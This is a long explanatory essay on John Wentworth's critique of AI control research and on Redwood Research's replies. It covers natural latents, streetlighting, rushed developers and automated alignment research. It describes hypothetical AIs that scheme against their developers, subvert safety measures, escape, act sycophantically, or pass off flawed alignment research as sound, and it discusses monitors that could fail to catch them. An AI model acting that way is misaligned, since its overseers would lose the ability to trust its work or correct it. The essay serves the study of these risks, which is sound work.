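# John Wentworth's argument that near-term AI safety work neglects the hard problem

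## The dispute, the people and the terms

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the aims people intend for them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who publishes mainly on the web forum LessWrong, has argued that most of his colleagues are preparing for the wrong AI systems. His main opponents work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two sides disagree about whether safety researchers should work on measures that today's companies could adopt soon or on aligning superintelligence directly.

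Wentworth expects that if AI causes a catastrophe, the cause will be superintelligence, AI far stronger than the systems most safety research focuses on. He therefore thinks that research does little to prevent such a catastrophe.

Redwood answers that the first very useful AIs may deliberately work against their developers, and that stopping such AIs from succeeding reduces the danger across a wide range of futures. In a comment on Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood wrote that he saw no good reason in the post to devote less than about 20 percent of safety research to that task.

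### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Early transformative AI, which comes before it, is roughly at human level and is the first AI able to speed up research greatly. Wentworth bases his 2025 argument on a model with only these two stages. He says the model is deliberately oversimplified, but he thinks its conclusions would still hold with more stages.

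The hard problem is aligning AI much more capable than people. Nobody can safely test proposed solutions by trial and error, because on Wentworth's account a failed test on a superintelligence could kill everyone. An engineer who doubts a bridge design, by contrast, can load a scale model until it breaks.

Prosaic alignment is safety research that uses present machine-learning methods and models, in the expectation that no new theory of intelligence will be needed. Wentworth doubts that most of it will carry over even to moderately different AI systems. He thinks the field came to concentrate on it through "streetlighting", which means choosing research problems because they are easy to make progress on, not because they matter most. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) opens with the old joke that the word comes from, in which a drunk loses his keys in a park and looks for them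 under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

An AI's work can go wrong through scheming or slop. Scheming is an AI's deliberate, hidden pursuit of aims its developers would reject, like a bookkeeper showing the owner tidy accounts while stealing from him. Slop is work by an AI that looks sound at first glance but isn't, with no intent to deceive. A tiler who never learned about waterproofing can leave a handsome shower with a wall rotting behind it and sincerely believe he did the job well. An owner who checks only for dishonesty will miss the tiler's mistake. Wentworth thinks slop is the larger danger.

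AI control is research on safety measures meant to prevent catastrophe even if an AI is misaligned (has aims its developers did not intend) and tries to subvert those measures. Wentworth opens his 2025 post by quoting the agenda's advocates, who want AI companies to make sure their safety measures rule out unacceptable harm even when misaligned AIs "intentionally try to subvert" them. They say companies could meet this standard for early transformative AI without fundamental research breakthroughs. Control has a narrower aim than alignment, because an AI could be under control in this sense and still have aims its developers would hate.

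Wentworth interprets that definition as limiting control research to intentional deception and to early transformative AI. Shlegeris called the post a reasonable statement of control's main limitations, though he thinks control probably also helps with AI that is "moderately superintelligent". He counts getting useful research out of AIs that scheme as part of control, and treats getting useful research out of AIs that do not scheme as a separate problem. Slop belongs to this separate problem.

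A rushed developer is an AI company that, out of haste or indifference, will adopt only safety measures that take little money or effort. The value of such measures, when they are imperfect, depends partly on how many rushed developers there are. A crux is a point of disagreement that, if settled, would change a party's conclusion.

### What Wentworth works on instead

Wentworth says he has only an undergraduate degree but has studied widely outside it. He does much of his research with David Lorell. By 2022 he already had a plan to understand agency through natural abstractions, which he discussed on the podcast AXRP in the episode *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The conversation also covered sugar-seeking bacteria and financial markets.

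The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that different minds living in the same world settle on the same high-level concepts. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), the latest in a series of reviews he writes around the end of each year, explains it with a box of gas. Any real observer has some uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, and each collision between two molecules multiplies it. Before long, the only information that still helps anyone predict the gas is the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, which collisions cannot change. A superintelligence would have to summarise the gas in the same way a physics student does, because the collisions determine which information remains useful, whoever is observing.

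Wentworth's plan for alignment depends on this being true of much more than gases. The plan has changed little since his *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). Researchers would first clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, well enough to read an AI's internal workings with methods that keep working on later systems. They would then look through the AI's concepts for a good target and point the AI at it. Wentworth calls this last step retargeting the search. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, describes it as finding the part of an AI that works like a statement of its goals and putting the user's values there, expressed in concepts the AI already has. Researchers would have nothing to point a superintelligence at if it had no concept resembling anything people care about.

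Some evidence suggests that minds do converge. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to work out from scratch what a word might refer to. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations. But this evidence comes only from people and present-day AI, so the case that a superintelligence would also converge rests on arguments like the one about the gas.

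It also falls short of a guarantee. Two models of the world can make exactly the same predictions but have different internal structures, a problem that Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine. They ask when one mind can be certain that its concepts translate into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated chunks of one gas. Alice and Bob may explain what they observe with different hidden variables, which statisticians call latents. A latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions.

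- Mediation: given Λ, the two observables carry no further information about each other, so that P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]. The bias of a die does this for a series of rolls, since it accounts for everything the rolls have in common.
- Redundancy: either observable alone is enough to fix Λ. In symbols, the remaining uncertainties H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are zero, or no larger than some small error ε. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is an example, because any small patch of the bicycle gives it away.

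The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. The two chunks have the same temperature, and an observer who knows it learns nothing about one chunk from the detailed state of the other.

The main theorem follows quickly. The setup requires Bob's latent to satisfy mediation, so all the information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through it. If Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, it consists entirely of this shared information. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's, so his concept can be translated into hers. The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For a translation to be guaranteed whatever latent Bob uses, Alice's latent must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

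The result matters for alignment because Alice could be a person and Bob an AI. A human concept that meets the conditions would then have a counterpart somewhere in the AI's model, however strange that model is. But Alice and Bob must already agree in their predictions and in how they divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and many sets of observables have no natural latent. The proof also shows that a translation exists without giving a method for finding it inside a neural network.

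### Where that work stood at the end of 2025

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold on the core problem, and arguably the only rigorous one anybody has so far. By then he and Lorell had moved their main effort to finding the next foothold, and they did not know what it would look like.

They were searching from two directions. One was to start from the physical world and work out which properties of a system make a particular summary of it the right one, as chaos does for the gas. This led to the theory of natural latents, which covers a good deal about which information a high-level description must contain, but much less about how to represent that information or what laws connect the resulting variables. The other was to start from minds: researchers would train several kinds of neural network on real-world data and look for regularities in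 how the networks store what they learn. Wentworth calls this side wide open.

In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on natural latents. They hoped it would let users change a picture in terms of human concepts. It did not work very well, they learned little from the failure, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake. Several weeks spent applying the theory to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

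Another setback was mathematical. In August 2025, johnswentworth (Wentworth's LessWrong username) and Lorell (2025) claimed in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that one can replace an approximately natural latent with a fresh version, drawn from one observable alone, and keep the redundancy condition approximately intact. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them that they were wrong. On 31 October, Lorell (2025) published a replacement proof in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The new proof covers mediation as well as redundancy, and it keeps each new error within five times the sum of the old ones. It measures error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whereas the failed proof used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another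 and the one behind nearly all of the pair's earlier work. Lorell wrote that they were not sure whether to switch the rest of the theory to the new measure.

Some readers of the 2025 review doubted the whole direction. One argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that holds them, so they might be natural for people but not for an AI. Another objected to retargeting, arguing that a mind has no single place where its goals sit, and that changing its values to something precise may be about as hard as writing a new mind. A third replied that people can readily make good plans for goals they do not hold, which suggests that planning can be separated from goals more easily than the second reader thought. The second reader allowed that this might work for ten minutes of effort on a mathematics problem, but was much less sure that it would work for fifty years of effort.

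The objection about love and humour looks like the more serious of the two for Wentworth's plan. The theorem applies only to concepts that satisfy its conditions, and it is an open question whether the things people value do. Temperature is an encouraging example partly because it is a property of the gas.

The survey entry *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers are working on this. Wentworth expects to hand some of the work to AI if powerful systems arrive soon, but he thinks human understanding would still be the bottleneck, since someone has to tell slop from progress. He and Lorell therefore plan to keep working on foundations until very late.

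### Redwood Research and the three posts

The other side includes Shlegeris, whom Wentworth describes as one of the main proponents of AI control, and his Redwood colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who also argues for it. Greenblatt has not claimed that control settles what happens later. One reader of the 2025 post quotes him as writing, around March 2024, that he and his colleagues should get a concrete plan for what to do with smarter systems.

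Wentworth made his case in three main posts over almost two years. The first, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, appeared on 9 March 2023. It begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. Wentworth argues that people who outsource thinking they could not do themselves end up in that client's position by default.

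Wentworth then made the streetlighting argument in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He had hoped the field would settle on a shared framework and then speed up, but wrote there that this hope was basically dead.

*The Case Against AI Control Research*, published in January 2025, is the post in which Wentworth criticizes Redwood's agenda by name. He wrote it reluctantly. In an addendum, he says that other people asked him to write it, and that fights over other researchers' agendas give him headaches and never seem to teach him anything useful. One of those people confirmed the request in the comments. Shlegeris also replied there. Wentworth answered him about eight months later, writing that they had found a crux, the importance of scheming in early transformative AI, but had never debated it.

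## The claim that the field drifts toward easy problems

Wentworth wrote *The Field of AI Alignment* to explain why most safety researchers work on problems that he thinks will not decide the outcome. Near the start, he says he will mostly take it as given that streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are easy, is widespread, because answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. For those arguments, he links to his earlier posts and to one by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a pioneer of theoretical work on alignment. He also apologises to the researchers he describes, because he has to guess at their thinking and knows they will find his guesses unfair.

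### Alice, Bob and the funders

Wentworth attributes the drift mainly to selection. He imagines two newcomers with computer science degrees, Alice and Bob (not the pair in the theorem above). Alice spends a few months on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), while Bob spends a few months on debate.

ELK is the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows when they have no way to check. The usual example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners watch through a camera and train the AI to answer questions by rewarding answers that look right to them. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, an AI that has learned to answer truthfully will report the theft, but one that has learned to predict what the owners would conclude from the footage will report that the diamond is safe. Whenever the owners can see what happened, both AIs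 give the same answer, so the training rewards them equally. Watching more footage won't solve this, so the owners need another way to get the truthful AI.

In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that the judge will spot a lie more easily when an opponent points it out.

After those few months, Alice understands why ELK is hard. She correctly sees that she is making no progress on it and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck. But funders can easily see that Bob is producing something, and they can hardly measure how much his work helps humanity survive. If Alice had stayed, she might have burned out, or funders might have noticed that she had no output and dropped her. Wentworth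 argues that if this happens across a whole field, most of the people left in it will be working on easy problems.

Some readers recognised themselves in this argument. One said they had spent months at a time on the hard version of the problem, isolated and unfunded, and had burned out after each of several attempts. A junior researcher wrote that short grants had kept them focused on publishing papers for longer than made sense. Another reader suggested that people publish their failures, since a field that hears only from people who succeed on easier problems will keep copying them.

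The mechanism is believable, but it would also operate in a field whose easy problems were the important ones. Wentworth acknowledges that under his model it is "totally possible" that the easy things are the right things to focus on. So selection could explain a drift toward unimportant work, but it does not show that such a drift exists.

Wentworth does not count how researchers or money are divided among research agendas. His commenters relied only on their own acquaintances, and they disagreed. One had met between 100 and 200 AI safety people in about two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable things. Another thought about 90 percent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem, and named Redwood among the organisations doing it. Each also used their own standard for what counts as good work.

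Wentworth's story is not enough to support the stronger charge that easy work crowds out ambitious work. Alice leaves because ELK is too hard for her, and she would have left even if Bob had never received a grant. Bob would crowd her out only if his success drew away money or newcomers that would otherwise have gone to problems like hers. One commenter came closer to that claim. The commenter thought prosaic research was valuable but much less neglected than theory, so an extra researcher would do more good in theory, and worried that it would be harder to move talent into theory if prosaic work dominated the field.

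Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, offered a different explanation for the shortage of theorists. MIRI, the best-known advocate of the theoretical agenda, had more or less declared defeat. Many people concluded that anything resembling its approach was doomed, and its pessimism discouraged them from trying. If she is right, theory lost people partly for a reason that has little to do with funders preferring Bob.

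### The companies and the flinch

Wentworth thinks selection also shapes what AI companies believe. He imagines a chief executive, Sam, who wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence and needs a safety strategy, perhaps as political cover and perhaps out of honest worry. Sam consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Wentworth says the names are arbitrary, but his readers would have thought of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started MIRI, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sees the risk rather differently. Eliezer thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul's view, read loosely, sometimes permits racing. Sam makes Paul's view the company's official one, and the version that eventually spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than anything Paul believes.

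Critics of the post objected least to this claim. In LessWrong's review of 2024 posts, one user scored the post −4 and called it unhelpful on balance, but agreed that people at AI companies have real incentives to think alignment is easy.

Selection does not explain why individual newcomers also drift toward easy problems, so Wentworth adds a second model, which he calls "flinching away". A third newcomer, Carol, is studying ELK when she notices the problem of sensor tampering. Researchers usually try something, see it fail and fix it, but they can't fix a failure that the AI hides from them. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. Within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start and turns back to something easier.

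In Wentworth's model, the researcher justifies working on an easier problem after she has already turned to it. She may introduce a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is useful progress at the margin, or that her work will help with near-term AIs, which can then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers whether her work brings anyone closer to aligning superintelligence, because she is encouraged enough by the people around her treating it as useful.

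Wentworth says the details of these reasons hardly matter, because a person argued out of one will quickly find another. That makes his model very hard to test, since a researcher who flinched and a researcher with a sound case for working on near-term AI would explain themselves in the same words. The closest he comes to experimental evidence is a workshop in which participants tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You in one go. He had heard that they very reliably invented simplifying assumptions like Carol's. But the workshop involved puzzles, so it doesn't show how often alignment researchers do the same.

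One reader asked whether the flinch ever happens, pointing out that people in the field win credit for raising new difficulties. Another answered that five years earlier researchers had admitted it almost openly, saying that the real problems were too hard and they needed to eat and have friends. The sceptic agreed that people sometimes choose problems largely because they are tractable, but remained unconvinced that they flinch. If Wentworth were right, the sceptic added, he ought to be able to persuade capable researchers that various agendas they like are doomed. A flinch might explain why someone can't see that their own work is useless, but it is less obvious why it would make them miss good arguments about everybody else's. One reply was that distortions spread, so a person who protects a favourite plan by denying that AI could become extremely capable will then miss the flaws in other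 plans too.

A participant in the same discussion made an argument that doesn't depend on researchers' psychology. This participant found that researchers rarely deny it when told that their direction falls far short of a solution. The researchers tend to answer that their work may become a useful part of something larger. But the participant argued that it is hard to build a part of a larger solution that nobody has designed, and that most of these researchers have done nothing to address that difficulty. This seems to me a better argument than the flinch, because a researcher can respond by describing what the larger solution might look like and where their work would fit.

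Later reviewers disagreed about the post's psychological claims. One called armchair speculation about opponents' cognitive deficits their least favourite kind of LessWrong post. Another scored the post +4 and found the flinching model insightful, but doubted that researchers must always start from the big problem and work backwards. That reviewer thought people with good enough taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity.

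### Recruiting physicists

Wentworth's remedy follows from Alice's failure. The field will lose everyone who tries the hard problem if none of them can make progress on it, so it needs people who can. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts often see approaches that others miss. He thinks the work requires roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, though not the degree. Having tried to train people himself, he thinks nothing substitutes for years of technical study. He blames the shortage of suitable people mainly on recruitment through effective altruism student clubs, which he says bring in fairly ordinary science undergraduates from fairly ordinary universities. He would also like the newcomers to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that their peers reward progress on the hard problem. He saw the beginnings of one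 at ILIAD, an alignment conference devoted to theory.

The claim about recruitment is one of the few in the post that readers can check against figures. A commenter speaking for MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under mentors, wrote that only about 20 percent of its scholars over roughly the last four rounds had been undergraduates, while about half were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. These figures fit poorly with the pipeline Wentworth describes, though they cover only one programme, and some of the professionals may have joined a student group years earlier.

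A commenter called aysja doubted that the hard parts call for a physicist's kind of ability. She listed creativity, good judgement and a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did, among the qualities that matter most. Wentworth replied that he had physicists in mind more for how much applied mathematics they know than for their raw intelligence. In his view, people usually start making progress when they notice that part of the problem resembles something they have studied and borrow the tools that worked there. He thinks anyone who can stay motivated can get most of that knowledge through self-study. Another reader asked whether he had checked that physics postdocs make progress on the hard problem, or whether they just spend longer looking at it without getting anywhere. Wentworth's evidence in the post is his impression of people he has met.

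### Can a field full of weak work still advance?

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, agreed that most prosaic work is streetlighting but objected to writing off the entire field. He compared it with research on making AI more capable. For years, specialists in language and vision dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching unrelated to real intelligence. They had some grounds, since the networks failed at reasoning that people find easy, but the networks turned out to be the way forward. Gao also estimated that at least 90 percent of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, contribute nothing toward general intelligence, and said that the field still advances alarmingly fast.

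Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but he complained that in alignment even the work that wins the most attention and imitators is poor. He also wanted research to be general enough to stay relevant after the rest of the problem is solved, when much will have changed unpredictably, and he thought prosaic work fails that test. Gao replied that attention had been a bad guide in capabilities research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and almost nobody noticed the paper that first showed how predictably such models improve with size.

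Gao then suggested interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, as an example of prosaic work that might generalise. Wentworth largely agreed, though he doesn't count interpretability as prosaic. He thinks 90 percent of it is bad but finds its selection pressures tolerable. He wrote that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times more time than it seems to have.

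Wentworth's view that interpretability is close to healthy is a large concession, because the area is popular and fundable. It produces papers and demonstrations on present-day networks, so it rewards Bobs, and another commenter complained that too many junior researchers were already going into it. Gao then suggested four more candidates, including debate and other ways of overseeing AIs that know more than their overseers. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI significantly smarter than people, though he made an exception for one mathematical theory of how networks learn and thought some of the rest might have political value as frightening demonstrations.

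Gao's comparison has a weakness too. People who bet on neural networks could train a bigger one and see whether it worked, but researchers working on the hard problem have no such test.

The reviewer who gave the post −4 went further than Gao, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritization, because researchers should weigh how much progress they can make as well as how much a problem matters. Another reader defended the drunk in the old streetlight joke, who at least has a chance of finding his keys if they are under the lamp. A third argued that if powerful AI is only a few years away, companies will not switch to a new way of building it in time, so work outside current methods may never be used.

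Tsvi Benson-Tilsen shares many of Wentworth's worries, but he thinks streetlighting is a reasonable way to do science on a large scale before a field has settled foundations. He thinks the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems that way, but that it would take a very long time and little time is available. Short timelines are a problem for both sides, because they leave prosaic researchers too little time to reach the hard problem step by step and theorists too little time to finish a theory and get it adopted.

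Other critics thought theory had the worse record. One called it a castle in the clouds and said the field's biggest intellectual failure was waiting too long to experiment on real machine-learning models. Another quoted the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy, who said people are really bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Theorists also disagree about what the hard parts are. Christiano wrote a 27-point list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. A researcher who picks the wrong hard problem can spend years on it without finding out.

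Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by the praise for it but thought the post dismissed a lot of solid work and risked antagonising people whom theorists need to persuade. He relayed his colleague Adam Shai's view that people who dislike the mainstream approach should show what is wrong with it or do better, and that ideas should be judged by what one can do with them.

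Defenders of theory replied that every technical field, including machine learning, studies idealised models. Mathematics does give some feedback, as when two readers caught the error in Wentworth and Lorell's proof, but only about whether a proof is right. The critics reasonably object that a correct theorem may not describe the AI that somebody eventually builds, and Wentworth's post doesn't address this objection.

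### What a careless company will accept

The argument so far treats ease as a temptation. But Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, argues for deliberately seeking out safety measures that take little money or effort, because in some likely futures companies will use nothing else. He developed many of the ideas with Greenblatt and published them in January, the same month as Wentworth's attack on control.

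Shlegeris begins with how cautious an AI company might be. The most careful company would want less than a 1 percent chance that its AIs escape in the first year of use, and less than 5 percent even if they try hard to subvert its safety measures. He doubts that competition will leave much room for such standards. He concentrates on a rushed developer that talks about AI risk now and then but doesn't take misalignment seriously, though ten people inside the company do. The ten can act because staff can start projects without much permission, but they have little political capital and can only make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

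This rules out most of what a careful company would do. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having about 3 percent of the company's computing power. Their measures must also be very easy for everyone else to live with, because colleagues will undo anything that interferes with their work. The ten can still use complicated methods if the complexity stays inside their team. He says that thinking this through made him keener on control research, much of which he believes keeps its complexity inside the team.

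He thinks ten such people could substantially reduce the danger, and that outside researchers could multiply their effect by preparing methods for them to use. If the careless company is clearly ahead, more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize research it can use over reducing the risks from their own AIs. If several companies are about equally advanced and only some are careless, the concerned staff at a careless one should focus on preventing a catastrophe there and leave research for the common good to people elsewhere.

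A researcher following this plan picks easy-to-adopt measures for a reason unrelated to enjoying quick results. Wentworth's selection model doesn't distinguish this researcher from Bob, since both produce work that funders can see. The difference between them depends on whether developers are likely to be rushed and whether the measures would work if they were, and the model includes neither factor.

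Commenters disputed the share of computing power. One had persuaded Shlegeris to raise it from 1 percent, the proportional share for ten people among roughly a thousand researchers, because everyone would find some of their requests obviously reasonable. Rohin Shah, drawing on his experience at Google, guessed about 0.3 percent, because the ten would not be a team that normally needs much computing power and the company would value their work less than other researchers' work. Another commenter thought 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, a group set up to work on aligning superintelligence, before withdrawing the promise.

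Shah did not think the figure mattered much, since people can do useful safety work with 0.3 percent. He mainly objected that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work. Even asking busy colleagues for information burdens them, and in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, information spreads poorly by default. Someone replied that he was generalising from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated. Shah was willing to bet that most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would recognise his description. He also saw no reason to assume the ten would be especially capable, and he expected ten random safety researchers to get little done. Someone else added that a company might learn to stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or give its most important project to a small trusted group that excludes them.

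These doubts weaken the plan but don't defeat it. Shah himself allowed that some measures might disturb other people little enough to be feasible. But the ten need more skill and luck than one would expect from the numbers alone, and a measure is "cheap" only if it also takes little of their colleagues' patience.

Wentworth's nearest answer is in a comment under his January 2025 post, where he argues that deep understanding reduces the resources needed for safety, so that even careless organisations can achieve it. The lightning rod is an example. Before Benjamin Franklin's work on electricity, nobody knew how to protect a church steeple from lightning. Afterwards a parish needed only an iron rod and a wire, and the installer did not have to understand electricity. If alignment turned out like this, basic research would help a rushed developer more than any number of improvised measures.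 But the research would have to be ready in time, and Wentworth does not expect to finish soon.

Another commenter objected that some failures are failures of leadership. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle Challenger's boosters fail, and managers launched anyway, though waiting for a warmer day required no scientific breakthrough. Leaders like that could ignore a solution to alignment no matter how easy it was to adopt. They could also defeat Shlegeris's plan, but it requires less of them because they only have to leave his ten people alone.

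## The claim that convincing bad research is a greater danger than scheming

Some researchers justify working on near-term AI by saying that it can solve the hard problem itself once it is safe to use. In March 2023, Wentworth had argued against relying on this in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* In the comedy sketch discussed in that post, the main obstacle is the client's own ignorance, so a better expert would be little help to her. Wentworth thinks the same would hold for people who hand alignment research to an AI.

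### The client who cannot judge the work

In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan the model has proposed. Its developers trained it to predict text, so it produces whatever would probably follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides they can trust the answer. But no one has checked whether the answer has anything to do with the merits of the plan. Wentworth thinks at least 30 percent of the people who want to outsource alignment would notice this mistake, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler.

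The client also has trouble choosing an expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who observed that people without taste can't hire good designers because they can't recognise them. Similarly, people who train an AI by rewarding the answers they think are good will reward both expert work and confident imitations of it if they can't tell them apart.

A client who fails in this way usually doesn't know it, so trial and error can't help, because it depends on someone seeing that an attempt has failed. Wentworth argues that a better interface would help only if its designer knew which mistake to prevent. Pilots of one aircraft kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the one for the flaps. Someone solved this by putting a little rubber wheel on the landing gear lever, but they had to know what the pilots were getting wrong. He therefore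 says that people who hope to outsource alignment should study how to align AI much smarter than people. Even partial knowledge would help, because a client who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to question the model's answer.

Readers objected that people outsource thinking all the time, and that most office work consists of it. Wentworth replied that outsourcing tends to succeed when the boss could have done the work or when the product is standardised. His uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to build an app for keeping track of customers, and it was slow and full of bugs. The uncle did notice these faults, which partly supports the objection. People might also notice the faults in a method for aligning superintelligence once it was in use, but by then it would be too late to replace it.

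### How slop leads to catastrophe

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth develops this worry into an account of how AI would most likely kill everyone. In his two-stage model, most of the danger comes from superintelligence, so the early AI's most important job is to work out how to align superintelligence. The worst thing the early AI can do is convince people that it has succeeded when it hasn't. Wentworth says many researchers put the chance of doom between 2 and 20 percent because that is how likely they think an early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for successful scheming but thinks most of the danger comes from other sources.

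Wentworth describes a company that builds an AI able to speed up research dramatically. Its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces slop that looks fine. The team has only ever worked on near-term AI, so it doesn't know what a solution would look like, and it can't safely build a superintelligence to test the answer. The company adopts the answer and lets the AI improve itself. By the time anyone notices the mistake, if anyone does, nobody can undo it.

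Wentworth lists seven variants. In two, the company's leaders are to blame because they never ask for the research or want it only to make the project look safe. In another, the organisation is too large and clumsy to carry out its team's solution and builds a simplified version that doesn't work. The AI may also be sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear, and supply clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas.

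The other three variants involve faulty checking. The team may ask the AI to attack its own proposal or prove that it works, and get arguments with a subtle and lethal gap. This can happen because an argument that satisfies the team is easier to find than a solution. Someone may examine the AI, conclude that it isn't scheming and take this as evidence that its research is right. Or a researcher may design a test to tell real work from slop, and the test may measure something else.

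This list covers more than slop, since in the variants caused by leadership and organisation, the company would fail even if the AI's research were excellent. The list shows that companies could fail in many ways without scheming. But Wentworth gives no probability for any variant, so the list can't show that these ways are more dangerous in total than scheming.

### More generations of AI

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), describes a plan that might make the problem easier by using several generations of AI, each only slightly more capable than the last. People confirm that the first AI isn't scheming. That AI then helps produce the evidence that the second is safe, and so on. The hope is that each gap in capability stays small enough for the current AI to handle.

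Wentworth answers in the 2025 post that the last AI before superintelligence must still solve the alignment of superintelligence. The AI before that must not only keep its successor from killing people but also get it to solve the problem. The same requirement applies to every earlier AI, back to the first one and the people who build it. Smaller steps may make each piece of research easier, but they also add places to go wrong. If five handovers each had an independent 90 percent chance of going well, the chance that all five would go well is about 59 percent. Real handovers would affect one another. An AI that did good research might catch later mistakes, and an undetected failure would make the next handover more likely to fail.

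People might also learn things from early AI that apply to superintelligence, but Wentworth doubts that present methods will carry over that far. He starts with o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. He imagines developers reaching powerful AI by making that reasoning several orders of magnitude longer, until it resembles the record of an entire simulated society. A person could read only a tiny part of it. Spot checks would help little because the meaning of any passage would depend on the rest, and summarising the record accurately would itself be a difficult research problem.

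Some part of the simulated society would probably be discussing deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned. An observer also couldn't tell what the society was going to do from what its members said. Wentworth compares the society to a charity whose staff talk a great deal about reducing poverty while their work has entirely different effects.

The example gives good reason to think that reading an AI's reasoning could stop working as a safety measure. It is less informative about other methods, and Wentworth acknowledges that the answer depends on the details of the work.

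### Is checking easier than inventing?

The slop story depends on people failing to recognise a bad answer. A reviewer of the 2023 post argued that checking an idea is easier than inventing it, just as a sudoku takes less time to check than to solve. A careful client can therefore benefit from an expert whose work she could not have done. If checking were no easier, the reviewer added, someone who had solved alignment would be no more convincing than someone with a wrong solution.

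The reviewer didn't think this would save a careless company. Developers could train an AI to explain its answers clearly, but they couldn't be sure it would still do so reliably on alignment research, where they can't test it. A careless company would also be likely to follow reckless advice. Checking can be slow even in mathematics, where Wentworth and Lorell's mistaken proof stood for about two months.

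Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examined the problem in more detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). He compares how people judge work in different fields. Some tasks have a numerical score, such as how well a model predicts text. Physics and biology usually require more judgement, but experiments settle many disputes, and people have a good record of evaluating this work. In philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, people think and argue, but they often get no result that shows who was right. Carlsmith calls this last kind of work conceptual research.

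Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, so he is fairly optimistic about having AIs do it. He worries more about conceptual research, which includes theories of agency and overall safety strategies. He proposes automating the testable research first and using a great deal of it to find better ways of judging the conceptual research, for example by studying how AIs behave on tasks that people cannot check. The goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build one without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

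Carlsmith and Wentworth both expect bad conceptual research to be hard to catch, but they disagree about how much conceptual research people must get right before AIs can do the rest.

Carlsmith's plan still requires some conceptual judgement, because someone has to combine the evidence into an estimate of whether an AI is safe. Bowkis and colleagues explain how that estimate can be badly wrong even if every experiment is sound. Suppose five tests would each miss a scheming AI one time in five. If their misses are independent, all five will miss it about one time in 3,000. If they share the same blind spot, all five will miss it one time in five. Bowkis and colleagues think research by AIs will make shared blind spots more common, because the AIs share much of their training.

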